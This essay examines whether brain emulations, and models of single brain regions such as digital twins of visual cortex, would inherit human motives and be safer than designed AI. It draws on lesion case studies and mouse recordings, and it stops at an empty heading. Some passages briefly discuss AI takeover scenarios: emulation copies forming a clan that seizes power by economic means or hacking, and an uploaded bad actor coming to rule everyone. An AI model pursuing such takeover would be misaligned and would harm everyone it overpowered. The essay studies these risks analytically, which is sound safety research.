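# Region-level brain models and the safety case for brain emulation

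## What brain emulation is and why it was thought safe

Whole brain emulation is proposed software that would reproduce the workings of an entire brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. No one has emulated a human brain. Neuroscientists mostly want such a model as a research tool, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) presents it as a way to study how neurological diseases arise or how cognition forms. Some researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for emulation as a safer route to powerful AI than designing a new mind, because a faithful copy of a human mind would have human motives and judgment.

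Proponents of brain emulation hope to avoid the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want and value. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, call a mismatch a possible catastrophe for humanity. Proponents think an emulation's goals and conduct would mostly fit from the start.

A partial emulation reproduces some parts or mechanisms of a brain and leaves out the rest. A region-level model is a partial emulation of a single area or circuit, such as the retina or the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes). Laboratories can already build region-level models, while whole emulation has got about as far as insects. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) describes how the company Eon Systems used the fruit fly's complete connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, to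 drive a simulated body in March 2026. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* puts a human emulation a few decades away, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* counts only a few hundred researchers worldwide working on it.

If governments restrict whole brain emulations for fear of creating software that can suffer, region-level models may also be the only kind allowed. Bradley and Saad find a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems that merit moral consideration, and whole brain emulations are one of their two main cases. So it matters how much of the safety argument still holds for models that leave out most of the brain.

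### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes how brain emulation is usually imagined. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and feed them through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would extract a three-dimensional map of the neural connections. Programmers would then combine the map with computational models of the various types of neuron and run the result on a large enough computer.

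The fullest early account of what would make the result an emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They separate emulation from simulation. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, let f be the rule that carries it to its next state under an input I, and let g be the rule that turns its state into an output O:

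x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance, whatever internal process produces them. It emulates the first only if F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states, which means it must produce its outputs by the same internal process.

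Brains complicate the strict definition because they are probably chaotic, so a tiny initial error would make any copy diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's error need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy may then behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original might have behaved. This matters for safety because a program with the same internal dynamics as a person ought to respond to new circumstances much as the person would, whereas a program that merely matches the person's past outputs gives little assurance about what it will do in them.

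Brain emulation is supposed to be possible without understanding how a brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that it needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. In principle, someone could have all of that without knowing why the whole system thinks, though they add that in practice some functional understanding is necessary, if only to recognise which data matter. The approach depends on what they call scale separation, the assumption that at some level of detail between the atom and the whole brain, the finer workings stop making a difference. If no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap guessed that the right level lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry of metabolites inside cells.

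Brain emulation appealed to people worried about alignment because copying a brain would not require anyone to write down human values in a form that a machine could follow, which nobody has managed to do.

The roadmap sets out successive levels of success for brain emulation. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database. Next is a "functional brain emulation", which produces generic brain activity such as slow-wave sleep. Above that is an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, followed by one recognisable as a particular individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. The highest levels are emulations that could fill a person's job, have conscious experience, or count as the same person, though the authors admit that they do not know how these last criteria relate to one another.

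Partial emulations do not appear on the ladder. Sandberg and Bostrom treat them as milestones toward whole brain emulation. Their examples are the retina, invertebrate ganglia and a V1 circuit, each reconstructed from a scan of one actual brain. Most current region-level models are built differently. In a sensory digital twin, a neural network learns to predict how recorded neurons in a sensory area respond to stimuli. By the strict definition above, this is closer to a simulation of the area, since training rewards correct outputs however the network computes them. The broad sense of "partial emulation" covers both kinds.

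The roadmap makes no safety argument. The workshop deliberately left ethics and social consequences aside, and the reasons the roadmap gives for interest in emulation are scientific, economic, personal and philosophical. Its contribution to the later debate was the claim that copying a brain might work without understanding it.

### Why a copied mind looked safer

One of the first full statements of the safety case is an email that Sandberg (2011) sent to a futurist mailing list, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* Replying to another member, Richard Loosemore, he loosely summarised several years of discussion at his institute and at another group concerned with AI risk. He began with how much has to go right with a designed mind. Its makers must first work out which motivation would be safe. He called this an "inverse ethics problem", in which they start from an incomplete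 set of acceptable behaviours and must find a motivation that produces all of them and does not misbehave in situations no one has thought of. They must then want to build in that motivation despite commercial pressure, and they must write the code without serious mistakes.

He conceded that human motivation is messy and unreliable, but it is fairly well known, and an emulation would have it by default. He also expected emulations to improve slowly. A brain is tangled and takes a lot of computation to run, so the easy ways to get more out of an emulation are to run it faster or to run more copies. No single agent would be likely to get far ahead of the others, and societies would have time to apply the methods they already use to keep unreliable humans working together.

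Loosemore had come to the opposite conclusion. He thought that engineers might be able to control the motivation of an artificial mind, but that no one could control that of an unmodified upload. People still disagree about whether to trust a motive that someone has designed over one that everyone has long experience of.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known version of the case, listing three possible advantages of emulation over other AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of the relevant chapter for a reading group, describes each advantage and Bostrom's doubts about it.

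The first is that people have a better understanding of how a human-like mind performs, because they have long experience of what humans can and cannot do. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile of the subject by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that this might help overseers notice and prevent unintended behaviour. However, this experience does not extend to modified emulations, and engineers can also try to design an AI that is understandable.

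The second advantage, inherited values, matters most to the safety case. Human minds differ much less from one another than from other possible minds. A copy of a person starts within that narrow range, while a designed system whose makers miss their target could end up with almost any goals. Bostrom doubted this advantage because inheriting values might require a more exact copy than an economically useful agent would, and because humans are often not very nice.

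The third is a slower takeoff, meaning a slower transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. If emulations are only faster and more numerous humans, institutions have more time to react. Bostrom was unsure that takeoff would be slower. He also thought a slow takeoff would make several rival powers more likely to emerge together, which he considered a drawback.

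Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence, but a second transition, from emulations to designed AI, might still follow, and he found the effect on total risk unclear. A perfect process might preserve all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but he expected a cruder one to come first and yield "a distorted human-ish mind". Even before that, he thought, the research would probably lead to AI that borrows from the brain without copying it, so partial progress toward emulation might speed up the technology that emulation was meant to forestall.

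Others proposed using emulations to make later AI safer. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon treated emulation as an unstable stage on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas). Emulated researchers could use that stage to make the next step safer. If one country reached emulation four years before its rivals, about the lead she gives the United States with the atomic bomb, and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than a living brain, they would have four thousand years of thinking time to work on precautions. Their employers could also test an emulation, restart it from a saved copy and test it again, which is impossible with human employees.

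Writers on AI risk who returned to the subject in the 2020s have mostly kept this hope but lost confidence in the timetable. They argue that we would know roughly what to expect from a true emulation. It would be a general intelligence, already aligned or mostly so, that could think fast, carefully enlarge its own abilities and help prevent the danger from designed systems. The more careful writers add that the emulation must at least begin as basically a human being, which may require getting a great many separate features of the brain right. A copy that lacked one of them might not be safe to switch on.

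### The inheritance argument

The claim common to all these versions is that a copied human brain is safe because it carries over human motives and judgment. Call it the inheritance argument. It has four premises:

1. Human dispositions, that is, the motives and judgment of a reasonably decent person, are acceptable in a powerful agent.
2. The organisation of the brain produces those dispositions.
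3. The copy preserves that organisation.
4. Running as software does not distort the dispositions.

If all four hold, the copy has acceptable dispositions. The copy may still be benign if any of the four fails, but not because of anything it inherited.

Premise 1 is about whole people, and we can assess it without a brain model. We find a trusted colleague acceptable because their traits are in balance, with conscience tempering ambition and second thoughts tempering anger. None of these would be reassuring on its own.

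Premise 2 leaves open how much of the brain is involved. A few systems may produce most of the dispositions that matter for safety, in which case a model of much less than the whole brain could reproduce them, or the dispositions may depend on nearly all of it. Evidence from patients with brain lesions bears on this question. The roadmap also assumes that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. This assumption is more doubtful for motives than for vision, since hunger, fatigue and hormones all affect what a person wants.

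Premise 3 requires the whole brain, or at least every part of it that premise 2 turns out to implicate. A model of V1 that perfectly preserved the organisation of V1 would inherit whatever V1 contributes to a person, but nothing from the regions its makers left out.

Premise 3 is hard to satisfy even with a complete copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo from 2026, distinguishes the fast dynamics by which neurons pass signals from the slow rules by which they change with experience. The fast dynamics look fairly robust, since patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The slow rules seem delicate. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, lack of sleep impairs memory consolidation, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably shifts cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules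 might therefore talk sensibly on its first day but drift into a different personality over the following weeks. Most existing demonstrations avoid this problem by freezing the connections, so the model cannot learn.

Premise 4 applies only when there is a person whose motives a strange environment could corrupt. A region-level model has no motives, so the premise neither weakens nor supports the case that it is safe.

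### Objections to the human template

The obvious objection is to premise 1. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) ask whether humans are safe at all. Humans wage war, favour their own kin, party and race, and fall for manipulation. A naive copy of the brain would reproduce these faults along with the virtues. Choosing an exemplary donor does not obviously help. The survey uses Gandhi as an example and finds that copying him would raise hard questions about identity and values. It also notes that high intelligence has never guaranteed good conduct. At a workshop reported by Wiley (2019) in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the worst case, that a single bad actor could upload himself and end up ruling everyone.

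I do not think one needs a villain to feel the force of this.

The evidence that people are tolerably safe comes from people who age, need sleep, depend on one another and can go to prison. An emulation might have none of these limits. 80,000 Hours makes a related point about premise 4, that even if the motives are copied intact, it is unclear whether they would last in such an alien digital environment.

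People have worried most about copying and speed. Salamon pointed out that one person's copies could form a clan with few of the coordination problems that slow down ordinary groups, and could take over by economic means or by hacking. An owner could save an emulation when it was most productive or most obedient, and restart it from that point whenever its mood changed. Recent estimates considerably reduce both the fear and the hoped-for benefit. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, at a cost of around $40,000 an hour, and would run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would allow twenty years of thought, rather than the four thousand she had imagined. The figures assume present-day hardware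 and a detailed model of each neuron, so they describe early emulations better than later ones.

Self-modification also threatens the argument, because it undoes premise 3 after the copying is finished. Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. At the workshop that Wiley describes, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, spoke of an uncanny valley of highly capable emulations that are not quite human. He asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some advantage. Under competition, somebody would presumably try it. Well-meant edits raise the same problem. In a thought experiment by Bradley and Saad, a company averages the scans of thousands of volunteers into an emulation called Emma, then confines her, watches her and modifies her goals to make her safe. Bradley and Saad are concerned with the wrong done to Emma,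 but her case is also a problem for the inheritance argument, since a developer who has to adjust an emulation's goals is no longer relying on what it inherited.

An emulation can also be stolen, and whoever obtains the file can run, copy or alter the person at will. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that the danger of emulation depends largely on computer security. They thought open development would make the technology safer if the machines that run emulations can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They leaned tentatively towards the optimistic view and recommended open science and open-source code. Even a kind person's emulation would be dangerous in the hands of a thief, and it would also be a victim of the theft.

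Defenders of emulation can grant nearly all of these points, because they only ever claimed that an emulation would be safer than whatever would otherwise be built. Sandberg, for example, noted that we have good experience of building complex societies out of unfriendly humans and none of restraining a single dominant AI. Salamon compared emulation with business as usual, which she did not think was stable either, and judged emulation probably better. She was least certain about whether emulation could come first.

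It has since become harder to argue that emulation is safer than AI. Sandberg was comparing it with a hypothetical mind that had an arbitrary goal, but the alternative now is a family of working systems that their makers can inspect and test. The 2026 memo argues that we see far more of the internal states of language models than we would of an emulated brain, and will have put much more effort into aligning them. That is a fair point about access but a weaker one about trust, since seeing a system's internals does not by itself reveal what goals the system will pursue under pressure. The memo's argument from timing seems stronger to me.

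It predicts that human emulation will arrive at least a year after AGI, even if AGI speeds up the work, by which time nobody may be able to make the comparison.

The comparative reply is also limited when applied to partial models. It lowers the standard for premise 1 from good dispositions to dispositions better than the alternative's, but leaves the other three premises unchanged. A flawed human may well be preferable to an unknown machine, but that comparison does not support a model of visual cortex, because such a model is not a human.

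Mineault and colleagues draw a different conclusion from human failings. They propose that researchers reproduce particular beneficial properties of the brain, such as robust perception or the capacity for cooperation, and leave out its known faults. In their scheme, a detailed simulation of a whole human mind bears on every part of technical safety: coping with unexpected inputs, pursuing the goals its designers intended, and letting people verify that it does. A sensory digital twin bears only on the first. Selective copying doesn't require a whole brain, but it gives up the default on which the inheritance argument relied. Someone therefore has to show, for each property, which brain systems supply it and whether a model of those systems has it.

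## Where human motives and judgment sit in the brain

A model of one brain region can carry over human motives only if that region helps produce them. Neuroscientists usually trace wanting, judging and acting to a set of connected systems, most of them well away from the visual areas.

Sensory cortex turns signals from the eyes, ears and skin into a description of the surroundings. When a hungry person passes a market stall, visual cortex at the back of the head registers the loaf on the table and the stallholder's turned back. The hunger comes largely from the hypothalamus, a few grams of tissue at the base of the brain that track blood sugar, temperature and hormones. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps the person awake and breathing. Its upper part contains most of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that influences how hard people will work for a reward.

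The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in each temporal lobe, responds to things that matter to the person, especially threats. The striatum helps to select an action and to learn from the result. It consists mainly of the caudate nucleus and the putamen, and belongs to a group of deep structures called the basal ganglia, which send much of their output through the globus pallidus. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, helps the person take plans, rules and other people into account. *How does morality work in the brain?*, a review of brain regions in moral behaviour, links the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, to emotion during moral judgment and to following social norms. It also links the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, to reward and punishment.

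If this division of labour is right, a model of visual cortex represents the loaf but not the reasons for taking or leaving it. But much of the evidence for the division comes from brain scans, which only show that a region is active during a task. Patients who have lost one of these systems provide a stricter test.

### Conduct after prefrontal damage

In *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, Loring and Meador (2006) describe a patient called EVR, a successful accountant who at 35 had a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Before the operation he was happily married, had two children and was a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. After surgeons removed the tumour, he had damage to the orbital and lower middle parts of both lobes.

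He went back to work after three months. He then lost all his savings in a building partnership with a former colleague. Several employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation, his wife left him, and a second marriage ended in divorce. Some days he did little except shave and wash his hair. He refused to throw away five broken television sets.

Psychologists who tested EVR found almost nothing wrong. Two years after surgery he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a score of 140 on a memory scale where 100 is average. He did well on a card-sorting test that often exposes frontal damage. One examiner attributed his troubles to emotional adjustment and thought psychotherapy could help. He also reasoned well about ethics. Asked about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had once eaten human flesh to stay alive, he answered that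 a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the man's illness and not to judge him. He still knew how a sensible and decent person behaves, but that knowledge no longer had much effect on his own life.

The location of the damage seems to have mattered, because the neurologists who first reported the case saw no such change in patients with lesions in the upper middle or outer parts of the frontal lobes.

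Doctors had missed this kind of change before. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the frontal lobes of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. A Harvard surgeon examined him and said he had recovered in body and mind, and for twenty years most medical writers cited him as evidence that people can lose frontal tissue without harm. Gage's own doctor did not publish a full account until 1868, when he described how Gage, once a capable foreman, had become profane, obstinate and unable to keep to a plan.

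Frontal damage can also leave a person's habits intact but make the surroundings determine which ones they act on. Loring and Meador recount how the neurologist François Lhermitte took two patients with left frontal damage into a room with a buffet and about twenty people. One, an engineer from a wealthy background, helped himself to food. The other, who had worked as a domestic servant, unstacked the chairs, arranged the glasses and offered to serve Lhermitte. Both thought they had acted of their own accord.

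These patients had all lived normally for decades before their brain damage. Loring and Meador also describe two people who suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old, one when a vehicle ran her over and the other when surgeons removed a tumour. Both scored normally on intelligence tests and grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings, but they came to lie, steal and attack people, and neither expressed guilt. The woman had a baby at 18 and showed no sensitivity to its needs.

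Unlike EVR, these two patients could not give the right answers to moral dilemmas either. They reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old might. They also did badly on a gambling task in which some decks of cards pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Most people learn to avoid those decks, and their skin begins to sweat slightly before a risky choice. The two patients kept choosing the bad decks and did not show this warning response. The same research group had studied more than 25 people with prefrontal damage acquired in adulthood, and found that they generally did not steal or assault anyone and more often harmed themselves.

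Two patients are a very small sample, but later work is consistent with these cases. Researchers who compared people with childhood lesions found lasting social impairment of varying severity after prefrontal damage, but not the same profile after damage elsewhere. This is probably because people need the prefrontal cortex to acquire social and moral knowledge as well as to act on it. Adults who suffer prefrontal damage keep the knowledge they already have.

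One of Loring and Meador's patients, K.M., improved after losing frontal tissue. He had fractured his skull at 16, damaging both frontal lobes, and developed severe epilepsy. He became violent and destructive, and seemed to enjoy frightening his neighbours. When K.M. was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes. K.M.'s measured IQ rose from 83 to 94, although practice and a change of test form may account for some of that. His temper improved so much that six years later he was one of the more popular people in his village. The diseased tissue had apparently been disrupting the healthy tissue around it. So the amount of frontal tissue a person loses does not by itself determine how their character will change.

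### Moral judgment after ventromedial damage

Single cases cannot show whether damage changes moral judgment in a consistent direction. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. The patients judged dilemmas in which the only way to save several people is to do something repellent, such as pushing a man into the path of a runaway trolley. They endorsed the harmful act abnormally often.

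*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage usually make normal moral judgments unless a dilemma involves seriously injuring someone by their own hand. In those cases they also decide faster and sweat less. The review also describes separate research which found that these patients judge acts mainly by their results and give little weight to intentions, which distorts their view of accidents and failed attempts to harm someone.

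*The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review of social choice, gives a reason to doubt that ventromedial damage removes emotion and leaves cold calculation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which cost them money and looks like too much emotion. The review also points out that the game involved real money, whereas nobody acts on their answer to a trolley problem, and EVR's case shows how much a person's answers and actions can differ.

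Moral judgment depends on the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, as well as on prefrontal cortex. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave similar dilemmas to patients with hippocampal damage. These patients showed more arousal in response to the dilemmas than healthy people did. They also approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often, whereas patients with prefrontal damage approved of it more often.

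A changed judgment is not always worse. Many philosophers think it right to sacrifice one person to save five, and *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* describes an improvement in some kinds of choice after the injury. People injured early in life show clearer signs of moral damage. In a later study, described in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*, they were more willing to break moral rules or hurt others for their own benefit, and one thought it would be fine to harm an annoying boss.

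### Fear and drive

A woman known as SM had normal intelligence, but a rare genetic disease had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Researchers took her to an exotic pet shop, where she handled a snake, and to a haunted house, and they showed her horror films. She reported curiosity and excitement but almost no fear. But she panicked when she later breathed air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide. The amygdala seems necessary for fear of external threats, but not for panic triggered by changes inside the body.

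Extensive brain damage can leave intelligence intact. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes patient R, who lost large parts of his amygdala, hippocampus, insula and medial prefrontal cortex on both sides to a viral infection. He had profound amnesia and had lost his senses of taste and smell, but his intelligence remained normal. The damage largely spared his basal ganglia, hypothalamus and brainstem.

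Damage to the basal ganglia takes away initiative more often than restraint. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (Bhatia and Marsden, 1994) reviewed 240 published cases. The most common behavioural disturbance was abulia, a state of apathy in which people lose initiative and have few spontaneous thoughts or emotional responses. It affected only 13% of all the patients, including 28% of those with caudate lesions and 10% of those with damage to the putamen or globus pallidus. Disinhibition, or loss of restraint, occurred in 4% overall and 11% of the caudate group. Because doctors tend to publish striking cases, these percentages are only a rough guide to how often such lesions change behaviour.

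Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, measured the deficits of one such patient, KD. He was outgoing until strokes at age 41 damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. He recovered physically within days, but he lost his job, never got round to claiming unemployment benefit, and left his beloved music system in its boxes after moving flat. His IQ was normal, and he was not depressed.

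In the main experiment KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then moved his eyes to a target. The reward in pence shrank with the delay after green:

R = 150 × e^(−t/100), with t in milliseconds

People need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement. Someone who waits for green and responds after 280 milliseconds earns about 9 pence, whereas someone who guesses well and moves after 63 milliseconds earns about 80. Guessing too early costs only 10 pence, so it pays to gamble. Healthy volunteers moved early on 42% of trials, and KD on 8%. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, he began to gamble too, and by the end of the session he was moving early on 43% of trials. A second drug, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, worked better, and he became more motivated and sociable in daily life.

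KD's strokes had mainly damaged the part of the globus pallidus that connects with orbitofrontal and ventromedial cortex. His drive therefore depended on a circuit and its chemistry rather than on any one structure. A model that contained every neuron in the circuit but got the dopamine signal wrong might reproduce KD as he was before treatment.

Lesions provide less evidence about the hypothalamus and brainstem. Tumours that damage the hypothalamus can leave people insatiably hungry, which fits its role in drives. But brainstem damage often causes coma or death, after which personality can't be tested.

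### People blinded by damage to visual cortex

The cases so far support the claim that motives and judgment depend on prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the basal ganglia. To test whether it is also true that motives and judgment do not depend on sensory cortex, researchers would need to study whether people who have lost visual cortex kept the same character and values.

Direct evidence of that kind is hard to find, because researchers have mostly tested what such patients can still do with their eyes. A doctor known as TN, for example, lost the primary visual cortex on both sides to two strokes and could not consciously see anything, yet he walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything. Studies like this don't mention character, but that is only weak evidence that character survived, since Gage's examiners didn't mention it either.

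Some people with this kind of blindness deny that they are blind and make up descriptions of the room. This is a failure of judgment, but it concerns their own sight, and their lesions often extend beyond visual cortex. People blinded by eye damage remain recognisably themselves, but they still have a visual cortex, which may be used for other tasks such as reading Braille.

Sensory cortex probably contributes little to what people value, but researchers have mostly inferred this rather than measured it. Neurologists have seen patients with cortical blindness for over a century. If losing visual cortex caused a change in character as dramatic as EVR's, standard descriptions of the condition would probably mention it. A subtler change could have gone unnoticed.

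### Signals of choice and reward across the brain

Recordings from animals seem at first to undermine this division of labour between brain regions. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, pooled recordings from twelve laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory collaboration. They sampled 279 brain areas in 139 mice and detected 621,733 units, of which 75,708 were well-isolated single neurons. In each trial, a mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to move the patch to the centre. A correct response earned a drop of water, and an incorrect one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

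About 0.5% of neurons responded to which side the patch was on, once the analysis had controlled for other factors. In the tenth of a second before the mouse moved, about 4% reflected which way it would turn the wheel. These choice signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker across much of the cortex, although the researchers could also read the choice from primary visual cortex. Activity in nearly every area showed whether the mouse had just received a reward. The researchers conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a few systems serve a given behaviour.

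Reward signals reach visual cortex. When animals learn to expect water some time after a flash of light, the activity of some neurons in primary visual cortex comes to mark the interval. Monk, Allard and Hussain Shuler (2021), in *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes*, call this reward timing activity and note evidence that it helps animals time their actions. Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, examined 54,039 units in six visual areas of mice that earned water by noticing when a picture changed. They compared rewarded trials with missed trials and with a later replay of the same pictures without any task. About a fifth of the units responded differently around the reward, and about two thirds of those became less active.

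Some of this activity may have little to do with valuing anything. Mice lick when they drink, and Meshulam and colleagues found that during reward, many brain areas showed a rhythm of about ten cycles a second that was closely tied to licking. They think much of their reward signal may come from movement. The comparisons by Souza and colleagues cannot by themselves separate reward from movement, because the mice also did not lick on missed trials or during the replay.

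Even if every one of these signals is a true reward signal, it does not follow that the animal's motives depend on the areas that carry it. Recordings show that researchers can predict the choice or the reward from a region's activity better than chance. To show dependence, they have to remove or silence only that region and find that the behaviour changes. Meshulam and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, silencing regions with clear decision signals sometimes had little effect. In such cases, another region may do the same job, or the signal may be a copy of something computed elsewhere.

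A sufficiently accurate model of mouse visual cortex would therefore contain reward signals but not thirst. It might predict when the mouse expects water, and even help time a lick. Finding a value-related signal in a region-level model is thus not enough on its own to conclude that the model has inherited a value.

Lesion studies have the opposite weakness. Damage can cut fibres that merely pass through an area, and K.M.'s case suggests that surviving tissue can do more harm than missing tissue. Loss of a behaviour shows that the brain needed the area for it, but not that the area would produce the behaviour alone. Running only a kind person's ventromedial cortex on a computer would not reproduce their kindness.

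### Why one missing system matters so much

These patients' cases suggest that the dispositions behind the inheritance argument depend on some parts of the brain far more than on others. Someone can lose a modest amount of frontal tissue and wreck his life despite keeping an above-average IQ, while much larger losses elsewhere may leave a person's character intact. Safety therefore need not rise in proportion to the share of the brain that a model includes, because an emulation could include nearly every neuron and still lack the few systems that made its donor trustworthy.

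The writers who warned that a copy lacking one human feature might be unsafe gave admittedly fanciful examples, and one of them has said that the argument would be better if it cited people with actual brain abnormalities. EVR and the two patients injured in infancy are good candidates. Their cases also suggest that it matters how the feature came to be missing. An adult brain copied without working ventromedial cortex might resemble EVR, whose carelessness mostly harmed himself, while a model that had to learn its values without that system might be closer to the other two patients, who never learned them.

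The comparison with these patients is limited because each had a whole living brain apart from the injury, while a region-level model has only one part of a brain. Such a model has no life to manage, so it cannot go wrong as EVR did. The worry applies to models in between, which are complete enough to plan and act but lack some of the systems that restrain people. Not every gap would make these models more dangerous, since one that resembled KD would mostly be inactive.

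Tests would not easily show which kind of model a developer had. EVR passed tests of intelligence, memory and social judgment, and his examiners found problems only in how he handled his money, jobs and marriages over several years. A developer who gave a partial emulation an IQ test and a set of ethical questions could easily miss a similar problem.

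## What a model of one brain region contains and leaves out

Most current region-level models are digital twins of the visual cortex in mice or monkeys. Researchers train them on recordings of thousands of neurons, made while the animal views pictures or films.

### How a sensory digital twin works

Mineault and colleagues describe a twin as a function from stimuli to responses, f(i(t)) → s(t). The input i(t) is whatever reaches the senses at time t, such as a frame of film, and the output s(t) is a list of numbers, one for each recorded neuron's activity.

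The network has a core that all the neurons share and a separate readout for each neuron. The core turns the film into a set of features, such as edges at a certain angle or movement in a certain direction. Each readout takes a weighted sum of those features to predict one neuron's response. Two neurons that respond to the same kind of edge in different parts of the image can have the same weights, applied at different positions.

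Some of a neuron's activity depends on the animal's state rather than on the film. Visual neurons in mice respond differently when the mouse runs or its pupils widen, so researchers often give the twin running speed and pupil size as extra inputs. They may also add eye position, which shows what part of the screen the mouse was looking at. These measurements all come from a live animal, and the twin cannot generate them.

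During training, a computer adjusts the core and the readouts together to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions fall from the recordings. A common choice for a predicted response r and a recorded response k is

loss = r − k log r

which is smallest when r equals k. The loss has no term for whether the mouse found food or escaped a predator. Training therefore rewards the network for matching the neurons, whatever those neurons were doing for the mouse.

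### How much of a neuron's activity a twin predicts

If a mouse sees the same photograph ten times, a neuron in its visual cortex will give ten somewhat different responses. A model whose only input is the photograph cannot predict those differences, so researchers leave them out of the score. Explained variance is the share of a neuron's predictable response that a model accounts for, from 0 to 1:

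explained variance = 1 − (E − N) / (V − N)

V is the total variance of the neuron's response, N is the variance between repeats of the same stimulus, and E is the model's average squared error. If V is 10, N is 6 and E is 7, only 4 units of variance were predictable, and the model missed 1 of them. It therefore scores 0.75, although it accounts for only 3 of the 10 units of total variance.

This is a fair way to compare models, but it treats any change between repeats as noise unless the cause is among the inputs. Some of that variation is random firing, but some may come from thirst, boredom or expectation, which matter a good deal to anyone hoping to copy an animal's motives. A twin could score close to 1 without capturing any of these states.

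Mineault and colleagues pooled the results of ten studies and found that explained variance rises along an S-shaped curve as recording time t increases:

explained variance = σ(a log t + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Fitting a and c for each area and extending the curves to a score of 0.8 gives projected recording times of about 3 hours for V1 in macaque monkeys, 8 hours for V1 in mice, and 26 hours for macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway. A single session with current electrodes lasts three or four hours at most. The projections are a best case because nearly all the studies used still photographs and tested their models on pictures much like the training ones.

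The first formula implies that enough recording will eventually bring any twin to a perfect score. In practice the core sets a ceiling, because a readout cannot use a feature that the core does not compute. Mineault and colleagues therefore give a second formula, in which C is the best score that any readout could reach with a given core:

explained variance = C × σ(a log t + b log C + c)

If a core has a ceiling of 0.7 and a neuron has been recorded long enough for the sigmoid term to reach 0.8, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. More recording from that neuron can bring the score closer to 0.7 but never past it, so reaching 80% requires a better core. A poor core also slows learning, through the term b log C, because the part of the response it misses behaves like extra noise.

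Improving the core takes far more data than improving the readout. In a fit to recordings from mouse V1, the slope a was 1.13 for the readout and only 0.15 for the core. At those values, doubling the data moves the readout as far along its curve as a more than 180-fold increase moves the core. However, laboratories can pool recordings from many animals to train one core and then reuse it.

### The 2025 model of mouse visual cortex

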